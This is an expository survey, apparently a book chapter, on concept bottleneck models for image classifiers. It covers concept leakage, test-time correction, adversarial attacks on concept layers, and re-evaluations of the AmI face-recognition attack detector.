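The table gives errors on held-out images. For x-rays, the error is the root mean square error, and severity errors are in grades on a scale from 0 to 3. For birds, it is the share of wrong answers. The standard model has no concept units, so its concept errors come from linear probes.

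| Model | Severity error (x-rays) | Species error (birds) | Concept error (x-rays) | Concept error (birds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.529 | 0.034 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.527 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.543 | 0.031 |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.175 | 0.680 | 0.093 |

On x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. On birds, the joint model misidentified 19.9% of photographs and the standard model 17.5%, while the other two bottlenecks did clearly worse. Koh and colleagues also trained a network to predict the concepts as a side task, without basing its species prediction on them, and its species error was 16.2%. Concept labels therefore improved accuracy on birds only when the species prediction did not have to depend on them.

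The bottlenecks predicted concepts much better than the probes did. The bird bottleneck's error of 0.03 means that it got about 3 of a bird's 112 attributes wrong, compared with about 10 for the probe. Most attributes are absent from most birds, so a method can get many right by always predicting "absent". The F1 score, which doesn't count correct predictions of absence, was 0.92 for the bottleneck and 0.77 for the probe. But the bird probe used only one layer of the standard network, and another layer might have given better results.

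A model can have a low concept error without looking at the right part of the bird. Because all birds of a species share the same concept labels, a model that recognises crows can predict "black wings" without seeing the wings. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes two studies that found this kind of problem. Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) made saliency maps for individual concepts and found that the maps also covered irrelevant areas such as the background. Raman and colleagues (2024) masked the part of an image that showed a concept and found that the models still predicted the concept.

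### Correcting a concept by hand

Test-time intervention means replacing a predicted concept with its correct value and recomputing the output. Suppose $f$ computes severity as 0.8 times the grade for joint narrowing plus 0.4 times the grade for bone spurs. If the model predicts 1 for narrowing and 2 for spurs, the severity is 1.6. If a radiologist changes the narrowing grade to 2, the severity rises to 2.4. This is hard to do with a probe, because even an accurate probe does not show how to edit the activations to change only one concept.

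Koh and colleagues simulated the radiologist's corrections by taking the correct concept values from the dataset. They started with the corrections that had helped most on separate data. On x-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the severity error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

The result suggests that a radiologist and a model could do better together than either alone, but no radiologist took part. Doctors use these same findings to assign the severity grade, so correct values were bound to be informative. In a field where experts disagree about which concepts determine the answer, correcting two of them might help much less.

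The bird results are harder to interpret. Koh and colleagues corrected related attributes together, so giving the true wing colour counted as one correction, and a large gain took several corrections. They skipped attributes not visible in the photograph. But the "correct" values were the attribute labels shared by all birds of a species, which nobody can look up without knowing the species. Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic because real experts make mistakes and birds of one species vary.

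Correcting a model's concepts can also make its prediction worse. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint x-ray model with $\lambda = 0.01$, replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. In a joint model, $f$ learns from the numbers $g$ produces, and with a small $\lambda$ those numbers can differ from the annotators' scale. If the unit for bone spurs outputs 0.3 for severe cases, $f$ learns to treat 0.3 as severe. When a radiologist then enters the true grade, $f$ receives a number on a scale it was not trained on.

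The independent bottleneck avoids this because its $f$ was trained on the annotators' values. It was slightly less accurate than the others before any correction, but the most accurate once all ten concepts were correct. It is therefore the better choice if experts will check most of the concepts, while the joint model is better if nobody will check them.

Other design choices also affect how much corrections help. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer $f$ of the x-ray model with a single linear layer, accuracy before correction stayed about the same but corrections helped less, and they could not explain why. In the sequential and joint bird models, $f$ receives unbounded scores instead of probabilities, so there is no obvious number to enter for "yes", and they used a score near the top of the range seen in training. A joint model that passed probabilities to $f$ responded better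 to corrections, but its species error before correction rose from 0.199 to 0.224.

An intervention changes a number in the model, not the patient's condition. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can make its arthritis grade more accurate, even though reducing the swelling would not cure the arthritis.

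### Birds on unfamiliar backgrounds

A concept bottleneck might also make predictions more stable when the data shift. To test this, Koh and colleagues built TravelingBirds, a version of the bird dataset in which they cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture of a place, with a different type of place for each species. For the test set, they shuffled which type of place went with which species, so robins might all appear against the sky in training and on grassy plains in the test.

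The standard model misidentified 62.7% of the test birds. The joint and independent bottlenecks misidentified 48.2% and the sequential one 49.6%.

The difference probably arises because species share concepts. Each of the 112 attributes belongs to at least 10 species, so in training it appears on at least 10 types of background. A standard network can learn a single simple rule, such as "sky means robin". To predict "black wings" from the background, a bottleneck model would have to memorise every type of place assigned to a black-winged species, and using the wings themselves is easier. The shortcut still exists, since in the training data the background determines the species and the species determines every attribute. The concept error was about 0.07, twice as high as on ordinary photographs, so the backgrounds may have influenced the concept predictions too.

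Koh and colleagues warn that an arbitrary set of concepts may not make a model more robust, and that the benefit also depends on the kind of shift. For example, if annotators had included "snow" among the concepts for the wolf classifier, a bottleneck could have predicted snow perfectly, relied on it to recognise wolves and failed when a wolf appeared on grass. The improvement on TravelingBirds depended on concepts that describe the bird rather than the scene. Even so, the best models were wrong about nearly half of the birds.

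### Concept leakage

A bottleneck is meant to guarantee that the class prediction depends only on the named concepts. The guarantee fails when there is concept leakage, meaning that the predicted concept values carry extra information about the class.

A dataset might have equal numbers of crows and ravens and a single annotated concept, "black wings". Every bird has black wings, so a model that relied only on the true concept would identify the species correctly 50% of the time. But $g$ could output 0.95 for crows and 0.85 for ravens. Both values round to "yes", so the concept accuracy is 100%. If $f$ predicts "crow" above 0.9 and "raven" below, the species accuracy is also 100%.

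The model's explanation for a crow would be that it has black wings, which is also true of ravens. The model separates the birds by the difference between 0.95 and 0.85, and the concept's name doesn't indicate whether that difference comes from the bill, the background or something else. Intervening would also cause errors, because a user who confirmed any raven's black wings by entering 1.0 would make the model classify it as a crow.

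Researchers express this with mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. In Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, a concept leaks information about the class $Y$ if its predicted value $\hat{C}_i$ reveals more about the class than its true value $C_i$ does:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

In the example, the true concept provides 0 bits and the predicted one provides 1 bit, enough to distinguish between two equally likely species. A predicted concept can also leak information about another concept, as when the shape of the bill can be inferred from the predicted value for "black wings".

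In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues produced leakage on purpose. They generated three independent random numbers and had a model predict whether at least two were positive. The model received the numbers in scrambled form and had only two concepts, "the first is positive" and "the second is positive". These concepts determine the answer if the first two numbers have the same sign. Half the time the signs differ, so the answer depends on the third number and the two concepts alone predict it no better than chance.

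They scored the model by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. A model given only the true concepts can misrank a pair only when both cases are uncertain. This happens a quarter of the time, and the model then ranks the pair correctly half the time by chance. The best possible AUC from the true concepts is therefore 1 − 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.875, which a network given those concepts reached exactly. The joint bottleneck reached 0.999. Each of its two concept values also predicted the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75, although the numbers were independent.

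Joint training encourages leakage because it trains $g$ partly to improve $f$'s predictions, but leakage also occurs without it. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues trained $g$ to recognise the handwritten digits 4 and 5 using images that contained neither, so the right answer was always "no". They then trained $f$ to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two predicted probabilities. With the true labels, $f$ could have reached only 50% accuracy, but with the probabilities it reached 69%. The probabilities varied slightly with the shape of each digit, and $f$ learned to use that variation.

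When concept values leak information, the named concepts no longer fully explain a bottleneck's predictions, because $f$ still receives only the concept values but uses more than the concepts' names describe. Inspecting the weights of $f$ doesn't solve this problem. In the experiment with three numbers, the first concept appeared more important to the trained model than it was under the true rule. Leakage may also explain some of the joint bird model's advantage over the independent one. The independent model's $f$ was trained without predicted concepts, so it could not learn to use leaked information.

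Users are unlikely to notice leakage, because it does not make the predictions worse. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that recognises men partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". The paper proposes comparing how well the learned concepts and the true ones predict the class, starting with the concepts least related to the class. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate mutual information instead, but they validated their measure mainly on synthetic data.

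A model can have a low leakage score even when its concepts don't explain its predictions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four types of model on machine-discovered concepts and reports class leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck, 0.098 and 0.108 for two newer designs, and 0.002 for a fourth. The fourth has so little leakage because it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts.

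### Removing leakage or containing it

Rounding each concept to "yes" or "no" before it reaches $f$ would make the crow and the raven identical again. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that do this, called hard concept bottlenecks. Rounding removes the most obvious route for leakage, but some leakage may remain. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can reveal a surprising amount about the data.

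Sinha and Zhang's survey covers several other remedies. Sawada and Nakamura (2022) add unnamed units to the bottleneck, so that extra information can be encoded there instead of in the concept units. Havasi and colleagues (2022) let $f$ use the image as well as the concepts. GlanceNets, by Marconato and colleagues (2022), separate the image into independent factors, match some of them to concepts, and reject unfamiliar inputs. The evidence for unnamed units is mixed. Mahinpei and colleagues added one to their model with two concepts, but it did not reliably learn the missing third concept and sometimes contained information about the other two.

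The survey scores ten architectures on six criteria, including leakage, response to corrections and robustness to altered inputs, and none meets all six. Some of the scores are debatable. For example, the survey rates IntCEM, an intervention-aware model, as preventing leakage, but Espinosa Zarlenga, who led the work on IntCEM, lists it among the models that allow leakage.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Annotators rarely supply every concept that a task needs, and a model restricted to an incomplete list cannot be accurate. In the crow example, no leak-free model can beat 50%. Espinosa Zarlenga considers "benign leakage" a better goal, where the model keeps extra information separate from the concept values so that correcting those values doesn't remove it. For example, a model might output exactly 1 for "black wings" for both birds and use a separate,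 unnamed number to tell them apart, so entering 1 for the wings would not affect its ability to distinguish them.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures the class error after replacing every predicted concept with its true value:

$$L_{\mathrm{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)), y\big)\big]$$

Here $g(x \mid C := c)$ is the bottleneck after the replacement. The model can reduce this term only if $f$ works well with corrected concepts and the remaining units supply the information those concepts lack.

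In a test on birds with only 22 of the 112 attributes, an independent bottleneck identified species with 47.61% accuracy. A model with the same 22 concepts, 500 unnamed units and the new loss term reached 73.31%. It predicted the named concepts almost as well and responded better to corrections. On average, it shared 4.31 of its five most important inputs for each species with the independent model, close to the 4.45 shared between two training runs of the independent model. Without the new loss term, the average was 2.01.

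These results are good evidence that a model can leak information and still respond sensibly to corrections, but they are less reassuring for someone who wants to check a prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that with an incomplete list, even a leak-free model cannot fully explain its predictions. But a leak-free model's predictions, right or wrong, follow from the listed concepts, so an expert who examines those has examined everything $f$ used. In a model with 500 unnamed units, all 22 concepts can be correct and fit the species while the background still affects the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but treats them as a general problem of deep networks and sets them aside.

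### Concept layers under attack

Concept values can also change when someone deliberately alters the input. Sinha, Huai and colleagues, in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-Based Models* (2023), altered images too slightly for a person to notice, which changed a model's concept values but not its class prediction. They tested models for digits, birds and knee x-rays on 500 images from each dataset, leaving out images that the model had misclassified or whose concepts it had predicted badly.

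They managed to remove 62% to 67% of the detected concepts in joint models and 44% to 56% in sequential ones. They suggest that joint training ties concepts to the class through spurious correlations, which are easier to disturb. But when they removed and added concepts at the same time, the values in the x-ray models changed more with sequential training than with joint training.

After that combined attack on bird images, the joint model still predicted the same species, but only about 20% of the concepts present before or after the alteration were present both times. Most of the concepts shown to a user can therefore change without affecting the prediction they are supposed to explain. One likely reason is that $f$ uses the exact scores, while the list shows only which ones exceed a threshold.

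As a defence, Sinha and colleagues added altered images with the correct concept labels to the training data. With the best version of this defence, the removal attack succeeded for 18% of concepts on digits, 23% on birds and 1% on x-rays. They tested the defence mainly against their own attacks, so a different attack might succeed more often.

Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, accept that some concepts will change and try to protect the class prediction. A neural probabilistic circuit is a concept bottleneck whose second part learns how likely each class is for every combination of attributes. The prediction adds up all combinations $a$, each weighted by its probability given the image:

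$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{a} P(y \mid a) \prod_k P(a_k \mid x)$$

Chen and Zhao prove that, if the attributes are independent given the image, an attack cannot change the class probabilities more than it changes the attribute probabilities. The second part of the model therefore doesn't amplify the attack's effect, but it doesn't correct wrong attributes either.

Their improved version can correct some of these errors because it also counts attribute combinations that are close to a known class. For example, a no-entry sign has the attributes red, circle and slash. If an alteration makes the network 80% sure that the sign is blue, the correct combination keeps a weight of only 0.2, and the other 0.8 goes to a blue circle with a slash, which matches no known sign. This blue combination differs from the no-entry sign in only one attribute, so the improved version still counts the full weight of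 1.0 towards "no entry".

This works only if the classes differ in enough attributes. Any two classes must differ in at least three attributes to tolerate one wrong attribute, and in at least five to tolerate two. Chen and Zhao selected the attribute combinations in their datasets to ensure these differences. If two bird species differed in only one or two attributes, a single wrong attribute could lead to the wrong classification.

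On a task of adding five handwritten digits, the original circuit's accuracy fell below 40% under the strongest alteration of a single digit, while the improved version's stayed above 80%. The improvement disappeared on traffic signs. Some traffic sign attributes always occur together, such as diamond shapes and the colour white, and the network had apparently learned to use one as evidence for another. An attack on one attribute therefore disturbed several, which was more than the model could tolerate. Training on altered images reduced this effect and made both versions more robust.

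The improved circuit classifies more reliably because it ignores attributes that don't fit. A check on individual predictions should instead report these mismatches, such as a no-entry sign that appears to be blue.

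## Checking a single prediction against human concepts

The explanation-conformity check of Nanda and colleagues compares the concepts behind a single prediction with the concepts people expect of the predicted class. A "wolf" prediction that depends mainly on snow would fail, because snow doesn't fit the class.

### Three steps and the people they need

The first step is to find the concepts that matter to the prediction, which requires evidence that a concept is present in the input and that the network uses it. The second is to compare those concepts with what people expect of the class, and the third is to accept or reject the prediction.

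The amount of human work in the first step depends on the method. For TCAV and concept bottleneck models, people supply labelled examples in advance. With explanations like those in Ribeiro's wolf experiment, a person has to name the marked region in every photograph. According to Nanda and colleagues, saliency maps require people to annotate both the inputs and intermediate parts of the model.

The second step depends on human judgement about the class. A person can decide each time whether snow is a good reason to predict "wolf", or experts can list once which concepts belong to each class. A program can then do the comparison, but the list has to cover cases its writers may not have thought of, such as a close-up of a zebra's nose.

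The third step requires deciding how much mismatch to tolerate. If the list for "zebra" has five concepts and the network detects four, the prediction passes a check that requires 80% agreement but fails one that requires all five. Someone also has to decide what happens after a rejection. A hospital might send a rejected x-ray grade to a radiologist, but a self-driving car may not have time for human review.

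### Necessary and sufficient concepts

A concept is necessary for a class if every member of the class has it, and sufficient if only members of the class have it. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025) uses traffic signs as an example. Being octagonal is necessary for a stop sign, so a sign that is not octagonal is not a stop sign. Being both red and octagonal is sufficient, so any red octagonal sign is a stop sign.

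If a network predicts "stop sign" and the octagon is missing, a check can reject the prediction. Finding the octagon does not confirm the prediction, because something else could have the same shape. Only a sufficient concept could confirm it, and few everyday classes have one. For example, stripes are more or less necessary for a zebra but far from sufficient.

Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, define a measure for each property. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the model predicts the class for input $x$ and −1 if it doesn't, and let $c(x)$ be 1 if the input shows the concept and −1 if it doesn't. Then

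$$\text{necessity} = \mathbb{E}[c(x) \mid h(x) = 1] \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \mathbb{E}[h(x) \mid c(x) = 1]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the inputs that meet the condition after the bar. Suppose a network labels 100 pictures "zebra" and 95 of them show stripes. The necessity of stripes is (95 − 5)/100 = 0.90. If the collection contains 400 striped pictures altogether, including shirts and sofas, the network labels 95 of those "zebra" and 305 something else. The sufficiency is (95 − 305)/400, or about −0.53.

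Both measures describe the model's predictions, not the animals. If the network labelled every striped sofa "zebra", stripes would score higher on sufficiency for that prediction, even though they would be no better a sign of a real zebra. Checking a prediction therefore still requires people's expectations as a standard.

Feng and colleagues argue that TCAV measures whether a concept is necessary for a prediction. Their proof covers a version of TCAV that averages the sensitivities instead of counting their signs, applied to a model's last layer. It also assumes that the model predicts a class only when an input's activations point almost exactly in the direction of that class's weights. All inputs labeled "zebra" then have nearly the same activations, so the amount of "striped" in them nearly equals the sensitivity to "striped". For the two to agree within 0.1, the cosine similarity between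 activations and weights must be at least 0.99875. Ordinary classifiers predict classes at much lower similarities, so a high TCAV score for stripes does not generally mean that the network predicts "zebra" only when it detects stripes.

### Four pictures labelled "zebra"

The table shows how a simple check that requires stripes would treat four inputs that a network labels "zebra". In each case, we assume that the network uses stripes when it detects them.

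| Input | Stripes detected? | Result of the check | Is "zebra" correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra in full view | Yes | Accept | Yes |
| Zebra behind a bush | No | Reject | Yes |
| Striped sofa | Yes | Accept | No |
| Random noise | No | Reject | No |

The check gives the right result for the zebra in full view and for the noise, but it raises a false alarm for the zebra behind a bush. The network may have recognised that zebra from its ears and mane, which are good reasons, but the list requires stripes. A more careful list could accept either stripes or ears and mane together, though its writers would have to anticipate which parts a bush might hide.

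The sofa is a more serious problem, because nothing in the explanation looks wrong. The stripes are there, the network relied on them, and people expect them on a zebra. Requiring more concepts would catch the sofa but cause more false alarms. If stripes, mane, ears and legs are each detectable in 90% of zebra photographs, independently, all four are detectable in only 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The check would then reject about a third of the correct predictions. Listing concepts that zebras never have, such as cushions, would catch the sofa without these false alarms, but only if someone had thought of sofas in advance.

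Many of the network's errors are probably like the sofa. A network that relies on stripes will tend to mistake striped things for zebras, so its wrong predictions will often show the expected concept. Suppose it makes 1,000 "zebra" predictions, of which 900 are correct, and the check detects stripes in 95% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. The check accepts 855 correct predictions and 60 wrong ones, so about 93% of the accepted predictions are correct, compared with 90% before the check. It rejects 85 predictions, and more than half of those (45) were correct.

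### An alarm for altered images

The noise image raises the question of whether the check also works against an adversary. This use assumes that sound predictions depend on concepts people recognise and that adversarial examples work through something else. If so, an altered image may get the network to predict "zebra", but the concepts that normally accompany a zebra will be missing.

An appendix to the TCAV paper describes a small experiment of this kind. A network classified the altered photograph mentioned earlier as a zebra with 99% confidence, and an altered image of essentially random noise as a zebra with 100% confidence. For both kinds of image, the TCAV scores had a visibly different distribution from those of normal zebra pictures. Kim and colleagues suggested an alarm that would use a dictionary of concepts with the usual scores for each class.

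They did not claim to have a defence, and noted that this direction might not be enough for one. They reported no detection or false-alarm rates, and their adversarial images only had to change the class, not the concept scores. A realistic test would need an attacker who knows about the alarm.

### AmI, a check for face recognition

Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, built a detector called AmI on this premise. Their example is a photograph of the actress Isla Fisher, altered so that VGG-Face, a widely used face recognition network, identified her as the actor A.J. Buckley. The eyes, nose and mouth look unchanged to a person. Tao and colleagues conclude that the network cannot have based its answer on these features and must have used others that people don't perceive.

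AmI first has to find the neurons that respond to each part of the face. Software outlines the parts in a small set of photographs, and people label the outlines as left eye, right eye, nose or mouth. Tao and colleagues used people instead of another network because they worried that a network's errors would obscure whether their idea worked. People only have to label the photographs once, and the same photographs can be used for several face recognition networks.

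To find the neurons for the nose, AmI takes a photograph and pastes other people's noses onto the face. Neurons whose activations change by more than the median for their layer become candidates. AmI then pastes the original nose onto other faces and looks for neurons that change by no more than the median, since the nose has stayed the same. Tao and colleagues call the neurons that pass both tests attribute witnesses. Because the threshold is the median, each test alone would keep about half of a layer, whether or not the neurons had much to do with noses.

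The two tests correspond to the two directions of an "if and only if". The first selects neurons that change if the nose changes. The second selects neurons that stay the same if the nose stays the same, which means they change only if the nose changes. A majority vote across ten photographs was enough. Each layer has between 64 and 4,096 neurons, and fewer than 20 of them were witnesses for any one part.

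To test the witnesses, Tao and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell from them whether a picture contained a given part. It was right for 93.5% to 99% of test pictures from the collection they had used for training, and for 84.5% to 97.5% of pictures of people from another collection. This shows that the witnesses carry information about whether a nose is present. But every face has a nose, and its shape is what identifies a person, as Tao and colleagues note when they explain why they swap noses instead of blanking them out. Their test therefore does not quite measure what AmI needs.

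AmI then builds a second version of the network without any further training. It weakens neurons that are not witnesses if their activation $v$ exceeds the witnesses' average $\mu$ in the same layer, and strengthens all the witnesses:

$$v'_{\text{other}} = e^{-\frac{v-\mu}{\alpha\sigma}}\, v \qquad v'_{\text{witness}} = \epsilon v + \left(1 - e^{-\frac{v-\min}{\beta\sigma}}\right) v$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the witnesses' activations, and Tao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 100, $\beta$ to 60 and $\epsilon$ to 1.15. A neuron ten standard deviations above $\mu$ keeps about 90% of its activation. A witness six standard deviations above the minimum has its activation multiplied by about 1.25. In some layers, AmI also crops the edges of the other neurons' activation maps and stretches them back to their original size, to disturb any fine pattern.

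Finally, AmI runs both versions on each new photograph. It accepts the prediction if they identify the same person and flags the photograph as adversarial if they disagree. The reasoning is that giving more weight to eyes, noses and mouths should leave a prediction unchanged if it was based on those features and change it otherwise.

Unlike the check on zebra pictures, AmI never compares a list of detected concepts with a list for the predicted person, so people only label the parts and don't have to write down what they expect. Nanda and colleagues object that it depends on hand-crafted features and is specialised for faces. Faces have the same parts in roughly the same places, so swapping parts between them is much easier than swapping stripes between a zebra and a sofa would be.

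### What the first results showed

Tao and colleagues tested AmI on seven kinds of attack, with 100 altered photographs for each. Some attacks added a visible patch or a pair of glasses, and others changed pixels too slightly for a person to notice. AmI detected 94% of the altered photographs on average and mistakenly flagged 9.91% of unaltered ones. On 1,000 photographs from another collection, its false positive rate was 8.97%. Feature squeezing, an earlier detector that compares predictions before and after simplifying an image's colours and smoothing it, detected 55% and had a false positive rate of 23.32%.

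Even a false positive rate of 9.91% would be a problem if attacks are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 photographs were adversarial, AmI would flag 94 of them and about 9,900 of the others, so fewer than 1% of the flagged photographs would be adversarial.

The table compares the full method with several reduced versions. The detection rates are averages over the twelve attack settings that Tao and colleagues report.

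| Version | Average detection | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Full AmI | 94% | 9.91% |
| Witnesses chosen only by swapping in other parts | 95% | 20.41% |
| Witnesses chosen only by keeping the part | 90% | 30.61% |
| Weakening only | 89% | 7.87% |
| Strengthening only | 58% | 2.33% |
| No witnesses for the nose | 93% | 27.41% |

Tao and colleagues conclude from the last row and similar tests that AmI is robust to the choice of face parts, because detection hardly falls when one part is missing. But false positives rise to between 18% and 27%. Choosing neurons carefully evidently helps the second network keep recognising unaltered faces, but it makes little difference to how many altered faces AmI detects.

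If AmI detected adversarial examples because it emphasised human concepts, it should have missed more of them with a worse selection of neurons. A simpler explanation is that adversarial predictions are fragile, so almost any disturbance inside the network changes them. Feature squeezing relies on the same fragility without using concepts. A version of AmI with the same number of randomly chosen neurons would help to decide between the two explanations, but the comparison includes no such version.

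### Two re-tests and a disputed setting

Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, concludes that it is not. He tested untargeted attacks, which succeed if the network names any wrong person. His altered photographs fooled the original network and evaded AmI every time. This 0% detection rate was lower than AmI's rate of false alarms on unaltered photographs. He had designed the attacks without taking AmI into account, and expected an attack designed against it to be more efficient.

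Carlini also criticised the original paper for not stating a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and how much they may change the input. Tao and colleagues told him privately that they had intended a limit of only a third of the change usual in such research. His attacks succeeded within that limit. He advised researchers to find out why an attack fails before calling a defence effective.

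The 0% and the 94% can be reconciled because they apply to different kinds of attacker. Carlini tried again whenever AmI rejected an altered photograph, and needed a median of 25 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance, about 3% would succeed and AmI would reject about 97%. The original 94% applies to single attempts by someone who doesn't check the result, while Carlini's 0% applies to an attacker who has a copy of the detector and can try until something works. Carlini's figure is more relevant for a security measure, unless the attacker has to make every attempt in public and risks being caught.

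Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, object that Carlini counted only altered photographs that AmI had missed, and that his result depends on the setting $\beta$, which controls how much AmI strengthens the witnesses. For the witness that AmI multiplies by 1.25 at $\beta = 60$, the multiplier would be 1.68 at $\beta = 8$ and 1.85 at $\beta = 5$. When Ma and colleagues repeated Carlini's attack, AmI missed four altered photographs at the default $\beta$ of 60 and flagged all four at 5.

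Their results also cast doubt on the detection rates in the original paper. At $\beta = 60$, they detected only 19% and 40% of photographs with patches in the two settings tested, whereas Tao and colleagues had reported 97% and 98%. They could match the published figures exactly, but only by choosing a different $\beta$ for each attack, from 8 for patches to 19 for one of the glasses settings. A defender can't tune the detector this way because they don't know which attack is coming.

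In a follow-up, *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, Ma and Ye (2025) generated 6,705 altered photographs with Carlini's code and counted how often each of five possible outcomes occurred. The counts show the drawback of the lower setting.

| Original network | Second network | Does AmI flag it? | $\beta = 60$ | $\beta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No | 4,241 | 437 |
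| Right | Wrong | Yes, a false alarm | 10 | 4,948 |
| Wrong | Right | Yes | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong, same answer | No, a missed attack | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong, different answer | Yes | 6 | 1,320 |

At $\beta = 5$, AmI flagged all 1,320 photographs that had fooled the original network, but it also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 (92%) that the network had identified correctly. The attack had altered those 5,385 photographs too, without fooling the network, so the rate for unaltered photographs could differ. Because AmI flagged nearly every photograph in both groups, its high detection rate alone is little evidence that it can tell them apart.

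The two columns are not fully comparable. Changing $\beta$ affects only the second network, so the original network should be wrong equally often in both runs. It was wrong 13 times in the first run and 1,320 times in the second. The first run contains only 4,264 photographs, and Ma and Ye do not say how the missing 2,441 differed. Those must include almost all the successful attacks, so the 3 missed attacks out of 13 are poor evidence of how well AmI works at its default setting.

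Ma and Ye also found that results varied with the operating system and the software used to run the network. AmI detected none of four altered photographs on Linux with one software framework, and two of four on a Mac with another. They suspect that the versions of VGG-Face for the two frameworks differ in accuracy. The samples are far too small to estimate the size of the effect, but a detector is hard to rely on if its results depend on the computer. Ma and Ye recommend that anyone who tests a defence report false alarms as well as missed attacks and repeat the test under varied conditions.

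### What survives of the premise

The zero in the third row of Ma and Ye's table may be its most informative result. If strengthening the neurons for eyes, noses and mouths made the network rely on the visible face, the second network should often name the right person when the original is wrong, because the visible face has not changed. At $\beta = 5$ it never did. It named the right person for only 437 of all 6,705 photographs, which suggests that it had mostly stopped recognising faces. If so, its disagreement with the original network is weak evidence about whether the original prediction depended on human concepts.

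Both halves of the premise have problems, although the failure of AmI does not refute it in general. Sound predictions do not always depend on concepts that people recognise, so a check based on human concepts would reject correct predictions that depend on an unnamed texture, such as the grain in a cat's fur. Adversarial attacks can also change the concepts themselves. In the attacks by Sinha and colleagues, tiny changes to an image removed or added concepts in a bottleneck model while the class stayed the same.

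The reliability of the check depends on whether a person or a network identifies the concepts. A person can still see Isla Fisher's eyes and nose in the altered photograph, because the changes to the pixels are tiny, but that person could also simply say who it is. An automatic check has to read the concepts from a network's activations, which an attacker can change just as they can change the prediction, so a probe can detect stripes in a picture that has none.

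A weaker version of the premise seems defensible. When the detected concepts do not fit the predicted class, something is probably wrong with the input, the prediction or the concept detector, and the case is worth a closer look. The mismatch could come from an attack aimed only at the class, or from an image very unlike the training data. A fit does not rule out an attack, because an adversary may have manipulated the concepts too.

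### Manipulating the examples of a concept

An attacker can also alter the definition of the concept instead of the input. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, made subtle changes to the example images from which TCAV learns a concept. One change made stripes appear unimportant for zebras, and another made the concept "corgi" appear important for the class "honeycomb". The network and its predictions stayed the same throughout.

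The damage could spread widely, because an analyst may use the same few example images to check thousands of predictions. Brown and Kvinge call these images a single point of failure. An analyst who used the altered stripes in a conformity check might conclude that the network doesn't rely on stripes and reject sound zebra predictions. Altered corgis could instead make a dubious explanation look strongly supported.

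Repeating the analysis with new random images does not fix this or any other flaw in the concept examples. Brown and Kvinge used 70 different random sets and still found a clear effect. The attacker also doesn't need access to the network, because striped images altered for one network also made stripes seem unimportant in two others with quite different designs. The effect varied with the class, concept and layer. For example, the altered images for "scaly" greatly reduced its score for green snakes at one layer but barely changed it at another.

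The attacker needs a way to alter the analyst's example images. That is unlikely if the analyst took the photographs, but more plausible if the images came from an image search or a public dataset. Analysts should therefore protect their concept examples as carefully as the network itself.

### Testing rules instead of labels

The usual test for adversarial robustness looks for a small change to an input that changes the predicted class. Dankworth and Schwalbe propose looking for a small change that makes the network contradict a rule. For a network that recognises traffic signs, they would first train simple probes to read "red" and "octagonal" from its activations. The test then searches for a change that breaks a rule such as

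$$\text{red} \land \text{octagonal} \Rightarrow \text{stop sign}$$

where $\land$ means "and" and the arrow means "implies". Breaking this rule takes an image for which the probes still report red and octagonal but the network no longer predicts a stop sign. A rule about a necessary concept, such as "not octagonal implies not a stop sign", can reveal a different fault. The network may still predict "stop sign" after the octagon has vanished from its activations, and a test that looks only at the class would find nothing wrong.

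Since probes and networks produce degrees of confidence, Dankworth and Schwalbe use fuzzy logic, which gives every statement a truth value between 0 and 1. In one version, "$a$ and $b$" has the value $\max(0, a + b - 1)$ and "$a$ implies $b$" has the value $\min(1, 1 - a + b)$. Suppose the confidence is 0.90 for red, 0.95 for octagonal and 0.97 for stop sign. Then "red and octagonal" has the value 0.85, and the rule "red and octagonal implies stop sign" has the value 1. If a change to the image leaves the concepts as they are but lowers the confidence in a stop sign to 0.10, the value of the rule falls to 1 − 0.85 + 0.10 = 0.25. Existing methods for finding adversarial examples can use this value in place of the class score.

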